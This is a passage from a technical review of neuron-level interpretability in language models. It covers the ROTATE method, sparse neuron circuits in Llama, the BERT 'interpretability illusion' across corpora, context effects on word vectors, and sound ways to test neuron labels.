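$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\left(\frac{z_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis uses a fourth power, so extreme scores affect it very strongly. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If ten of 30,522 tokens instead score 15 standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 17.

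Some evidence suggests that high kurtosis is a sign that a unit encodes a single concept. The researchers took hidden units that earlier work had matched to one concept each and compared them with random units from the same layers. The median matched unit had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random units in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. Kurtosis also rose sharply early in the training of a newer OLMo model, so high kurtosis is not just a by-product of random weights.

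Starting from a unit's weight vector $w$, ROTATE learns a rotated vector $v$ by minimizing

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ lists the scores of $v$ for all tokens. The first term rewards a direction that a few tokens dominate, and the rest keeps the direction close to the original weights. (The rotation here changes the weights of one unit, not the coordinates of the model.) Each round ends by hiding the dominant tokens, so that the next round finds a different group. The researchers ran 50 rounds on each weight vector, for 100 random units in each of two layers per model.

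The researchers used two tests to check whether the directions describe what activates a unit. In the matching test, a language model described each direction and wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the unit significantly more than the others did. In the coverage test, the researchers took texts that strongly activate a unit and found the direction that best matched each text. A language model then had to pick that direction's description out of five. The table compares ROTATE with the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders, and with chance.

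| Test and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Matching: autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Matching: random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Coverage: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Coverage: autoencoder features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Coverage: random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

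ROTATE does better than the alternatives everywhere, but in Gemma more than half of its directions fail the matching test.

Removing a direction from a unit's input weights provides stronger evidence that the unit combines separable parts. The unit's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed direction and hardly changed on other texts. Avrahamy and colleagues had the model turn a unit's output vector back into text. Removing a direction from this vector made the tokens associated with it 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different direction made them 14% to 24% more frequent.

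These results suggest that a typical hidden unit in the two models responds to several groups of tokens, which would rule out most units as word neurons. They don't show how many groups a unit responds to, because the researchers fixed the number of rounds at 50. They also show why a label based on a unit's strongest activations can be incomplete. A language model compared descriptions built from ROTATE's directions with descriptions based on the strongest examples, using texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activate a unit. It judged that the ROTATE descriptions explained the activation better in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

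### Small sets of hidden units

A hidden unit can respond to several things and still be a good unit for explaining what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "the parents". They held all the other units at their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They also removed only the chosen units to see whether the preference disappeared.

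Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many units when they chose hidden units as when they chose output coordinates. Llama has 3.5 times as many hidden units as output coordinates, so a smaller pool can't explain the difference. They suggest that hidden units work better because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. With an improved way of ranking units by importance, about 200 hidden units gave almost perfect results on both tests. With this ranking, the sets of hidden units were about as small as those of sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers had introduced partly because they thought hidden units were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma models.

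This is the most direct evidence that the choice of unit matters, because hidden units and output coordinates gave very different results on the same model and task. However, using 200 units to choose between singular and plural is still far from using one unit per word.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state that contains a given city. One hidden unit in layer 23 is active on "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing only this unit's activation made the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of 50 questions. Like the units that Dai and colleagues found for Dublin in BERT, this unit seems to respond to the topic of capitals rather than the name of a particular capital.

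Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of hidden units without choosing a task first. They ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the five units in each layer that mattered most for each prediction, and grouped units that kept appearing together. They then tested groups of up to 128 units on another 10 million prompts. A group explained a prompt if the prediction changed when they removed the group, but largely survived when they removed the other hidden units in the same layers. (They always kept a few units that matter for a large share of all prompts.)

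One group of six units, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence to measure the effect of removing units; it is 0 when the predicted probabilities don't change. Removing all six gave a median of 4.99. When they kept these six and four of the permanent units but removed the rest of the 86,016 hidden units in those layers, the median was 0.053.

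Removing any one of the six units had almost no effect, even though one of them could produce most of the group's effect on its own. This supports the suspicion that Niu and colleagues underestimated the importance of the plural unit in BERT when they found that zeroing it rarely changed the model's choice. Redundancy varies between groups, though. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one unit raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

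Many of the groups concern particular words. A language model classed 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases and 19.5% as making certain tokens less likely. One pair of units in layer 29 makes the word "fraction" less likely. In one example, removing the pair raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. A group of six units makes "each" more likely only where "each other" comes next, so a group's role can be limited to some uses of a word.

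The groups explained 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. A prompt counts as explained here if a group accounts for the contribution of at least one layer. If the same group must account for at least twelve layers, the figure drops to 3.3%. Other predictions may depend on many more units, or the method may have missed the right groups. It uses only the last token of each prompt and puts each unit in only one group each time it divides them up. Shilov and colleagues therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

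### What this leaves open for BERT

The results on the "an" unit, ROTATE and small sets of hidden units do not come from BERT. Llama 3.1 8B has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, and it predicts the next word instead of filling gaps. Each of its hidden units also has two input patterns instead of one. Avrahamy and colleagues note that ROTATE can also handle units with a single input pattern, so it should be possible to apply it to BERT.

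Baeumel et al. applied vocabulary feeding and input learning only to output coordinates. Suau et al. and Dai et al. studied BERT's hidden units but used neither test. Extending vocabulary feeding to hidden units would need no extra runs, because each run already computes all their activations. The results would also be easier to interpret. A hidden unit is practically off when its activation is near zero, so one could count how many tokens turn it on. Learning inputs for 924 hidden units would take as many updates as the original experiment.

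## Whether a neuron's label holds in other texts and in context

Researchers label a neuron from its activations on a limited set of inputs, but calling it a sofa neuron also implies a prediction about how it will respond to other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested such predictions on BERT-base uncased and found that a label that fits one collection of text well can fail on another.

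### One neuron, three labels

They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept only the last layer's output at the start marker, which is not a word but which people often use to represent the whole sentence. The neurons in this study are the 768 coordinates of that output.

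On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only the Quora data would probably have called it a neuron for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that many other neurons behave the same way.

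### Random directions as a control

To find out how common such patterns are, the researchers had two annotators judge each of several sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most, and others contained random sentences. A third kind contained the sentences that scored highest in a random direction, which is a list of 768 random weights. A sentence's score is the sum of its 768 activations, weighted by that list. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

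| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The gap between 80% and 14% shows that most of the patterns the annotators found were real. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a readable pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of BERT. The samples are small, so the true difference between neurons and random directions could be up to about 20 percentage points either way.

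The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but this average probably comes from few neurons. The four corpora have 5, 8, 6 and 6 sets, which add up to 25, so the 25 "neurons" seem to be pairs of a neuron and a corpus, and there may have been as few as eight different neurons. Some of the patterns may also come from the same corpus, since one annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

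### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes: the corpora differ, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there.

A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its vector. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region in each corpus. Merging the corpora would not solve this, because the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence in the other did, so a merged top ten would contain no sentences from the other corpus.

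Different regions explain why the patterns change. The patterns exist in the first place because similar sentences have similar vectors. If a question about song lyrics lies at the far end of some direction, other questions about lyrics will probably lie near it and score almost as high. The researchers tested this by comparing the similarities among a set's ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped more for sets with a pattern (0.026 on a scale up to 1) than for sets without one (0.010). The difference is statistically significant overall, but it could be due to chance within either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

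A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The three questions that appeared most often all contain a title or lyric in doubled quotation marks, as do the questions about songs that activate neuron 221. The song label may therefore reflect Quora's odd questions more than what the neuron encodes. But unusual sentences can't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

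Two of the six annotators found a pattern in fewer than 60% of their sets, while three others found one in more than 80%.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

The study distinguishes three ways in which a concept can be arranged in BERT's space, where each sentence is a point and a neuron's activation rises in one direction. If maths is a *global* concept for this neuron, sentences about maths become more common in that direction throughout the space. If it is a *dataset-level* concept, they become more common in that direction only in one part of the space, such as the region of the Quora questions. If it is a *local* concept, the sentences about maths form a cluster, and there is no direction in which they steadily become more common.

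A local cluster of sentences about maths may happen to lie at the far end of a neuron's direction in the embedding space. The ten sentences that activate the neuron most are then all about maths, and it looks like a maths neuron, although its activation is unrelated to maths elsewhere. Conversely, if a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might include one for each, and nobody would see a pattern.

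To look for global concepts without relying on top sentences, the researchers tested single tokens. For a given neuron and token, they sorted a corpus by the neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups (quintiles) and counted the token in each. The pair passes if the count rises at every step or falls at every step. Counts of 20, 26, 31, 40 and 52 would pass, but 20, 26, 25, 40 and 52 would fail because the third count is lower than the second. Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall throughout, so a pair with no real connection passes with a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%.

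The test covered the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus, which makes about 703,000 pairs with the 768 neurons.

| Pair passes in | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A single corpus | 22.7% to 29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four corpora | 1.9% |

In all four corpora, 1.9% of pairs pass. The chance rate of 1.7% is for a single corpus, and a pair with no real connection would pass in all four only about once in 13 million times. A stricter comparison, which is not in the paper, uses the actual pass rate in each corpus and assumes that passing in one is independent of passing in another, so that about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four. Only pairs that move in the same direction in every corpus can be global concepts, and these make up about 1.6% of all pairs, compared with an expected 0.06%.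 So BERT does have some global concepts. Baeumel and colleagues leave out this result when they cite the study for the conclusion that none of the concepts found in the datasets reflects what a neuron encodes.

Among the global concepts, the tokens that pass in all four corpora for the most neurons are the quotation mark (125 neurons), "can" (120), "is" (99), "are" (98) and "was" (97). The rest of the top twenty are nearly all function words rather than nouns like "sofa", with "god" as the one real exception. On average, a token passes for about 15 neurons and a neuron passes for about 17 tokens, so the trends don't match words to neurons one to one.

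Common tokens also have an advantage in this test because their counts are less noisy, so even a slight trend looks steady. The test counts how often a token occurs, so a neuron that tracks sentence length could pass the test for many function words at once. The researchers report the test only for neurons, so we don't know whether random directions would do as well.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the start marker, which is a larger limitation for the question about words. They could have missed a neuron that responded to "sofa" at the position of "sofa". They believe from an informal look at layers 2 and 7 that the illusion also occurs in earlier layers, and they suggest repeating the analysis on the vectors of individual tokens.

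### A word alone and a word in a sentence

Vocabulary feeding doesn't depend on a corpus, since it gives BERT every token exactly once. But each of the 30,522 inputs is a single token between two markers, which is unlike ordinary text. A label that fits these inputs may fail on sentences, just as a label based on Quora text fails on novels.

Similar inputs could also make a neuron's top tokens look more meaningful than they are. If "sofa" ranks first, "couch" may rank high simply because its vector is similar. As a control, one could check whether the top tokens for random directions look equally coherent. This would take little extra computation, because the scores can be computed from the activations already recorded.

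A neuron at the position of "sofa" receives different input when the word is in a sentence than when it is alone. When "sofa" is alone, self-attention can mix its vector only with those of the start and end markers, but in a sentence it can also mix in the vectors of other words. The word usually has a different position vector in a sentence too. LayerNorm then rescales the combined vector, so even the part that comes from "sofa" itself may reach the neuron with a different strength.

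A sentence can change which words activate a neuron most, because attention weights depend on the word itself, so the context can add more to the activation for one word than for another. Suppose a hidden unit, before its nonlinear function, has a value of 0.5 for "departed" alone and 0 for "left" alone. After "the employees", attention adds 0.5 for "departed" but 2 for "left", whose meaning depends more on its surroundings. The values are now 1 and 2. Vocabulary feeding would label this a "departed" neuron, although "left" activates it more in the sentence. Yun and colleagues found a direction in BERT that depends on context in this way. By layer 4, it responds to "left" mainly when the word is a verb.

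How much this matters depends on how much a word's vector changes between contexts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences, using the cased version of BERT-base. The vectors were less similar in higher layers. On average, a single fixed vector, scaled to fit each occurrence, would explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, after subtracting the share that a single vector explains for randomly chosen words. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied the most, although they don't have many meanings. Ethayarajh concludes that this variation depends more on the variety of a word's contexts than on its number of senses.

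Brunner and colleagues found that a token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks with every layer but usually remains larger than any other single token's. Most of the context in that vector comes from nearby words.

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared BERT's vectors for isolated words with vectors averaged over 10 or 100 sentences containing the word, on tasks such as finding translations. The isolated words did worse, but sometimes only slightly. For matching English and Finnish words, they scored 0.486, compared with 0.503 for averages over 10 sentences. A score of 1 would mean that the right translation always came first. Using 100 sentences instead of 10 helped very little.

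Vulić and colleagues found that the similarity between isolated words matched human judgements much less closely in BERT's upper layers. The correlation was 0.56 when they averaged the layers up to the sixth, but only 0.22 for the top six layers. Results from vocabulary feeding are therefore probably a better guide to words in the lower half of BERT than in the upper half. Even in the lower half, an average over sentences hides the differences between them, whereas a neuron responds to one occurrence of a word at a time.

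In text generators, however, results from isolated words can carry over to sentences, at least for a direction that combines many neurons. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted such a direction to the activations of isolated words and tested it on other words inside Wikipedia sentences. In Llama 2 7B, the direction scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 in sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the twelve models tested lost more than 0.04 at the layer where the effect was strongest. This result may not extend to a single neuron, which has no other neurons to average out the influence of the context.

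Baeumel and colleagues left open whether their results hold for words in sentences. Vocabulary feeding with context would be feasible. Ten sentences for each token would take at most 305,220 runs, and fewer in practice because each sentence contains many tokens. One would have to rank tokens by their average activation rather than their highest, because common words have more chances to produce an extreme value. Real contexts might also raise words' highest activations, which would narrow the 33-fold gap between words and learned inputs, but a fair comparison would require putting the learned input in a sentence too.

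### How to test a label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why the inputs that activate a neuron can't confirm its label on their own. In it, a neuron is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The last column gives the overlap score that Mu and Andreas used for logical formulas.

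| Label | Active inputs that fit the label | Inputs fitting the label that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

"Animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so it looks as good as "pet" if we check only those pictures. "Dog" and "cat" also look as good as "pet" if we check only whether pictures that fit the label activate the neuron. The overlap score distinguishes "pet" from all three labels.

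Word labels are likely to be too broad or too narrow. For example, "light" is too broad a label for a neuron that responds to the word only as a noun, and vocabulary feeding can't reveal this because it presents each word without context. If a polysemantic neuron responds to both "sofa" and "tariff", calling it a sofa neuron is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels on neurons from image and language models. They took a good label and either randomly removed half of the inputs it covers or randomly added enough to double them. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed, including correlation and the overlap score. The difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the label and on inputs that don't often failed to fall when the label became too narrow. Most failures occurred with neurons that are rarely active, as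 one would expect of a neuron for a single word.

In the best-known attempt to label neurons automatically, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. They scored each description by how well the predicted activations correlated with the real ones. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons (0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. Even those scores may be too high, because half of the test inputs were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues found that with this kind of sample, correlation often fails to detect that a label is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that ask people to rate labels against a neuron's top inputs, and has its own raters label inputs from the whole range of activations.

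For one of BERT's neurons, a sound test of the label "sofa" could go as follows:

1. Write the label using one part of one corpus, and keep that part out of the test.
2. Test it on several corpora of different kinds, such as novels and encyclopedia articles, and report each result separately.
3. Sample from the whole range of activations. A thousand random sentences will probably not contain "sofa" at all, so add some that do, and weight the results by how common the word is in ordinary text.
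4. Add counterexamples. If the label is right, replacing "sofa" with "couch" or "armchair" in the same sentence should lower the activation sharply, while moving "sofa" to an unusual sentence should not.
5. Score the label with a measure that penalizes both kinds of mistake, such as correlation.
6. Label and test random directions from the same layer in exactly the same way.

If random directions do as well as the neuron in the last step, the label may still be accurate, but nothing distinguishes the neuron from an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

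Avrahamy and colleagues took several of these steps when they compared neuron descriptions, though for hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B. ROTATE's descriptions clearly beat those based on top examples when tested on moderately strong examples. The comparison also used the strongest examples from two corpora. On the corpus used to produce the descriptions, ROTATE and one of the two older methods were almost tied, but on the other corpus ROTATE was clearly ahead. The older descriptions thus did worst on the kinds of text that had not been used to produce them, much as the song label for neuron 221 did. But such a comparison only ranks two descriptions. It used texts that activate the unit, so it could not detect a description that also fits thousands of texts on which the unit stays off. A separate test by the same researchers did include texts that should not activate the unit, but a language model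 wrote them for the test, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow.
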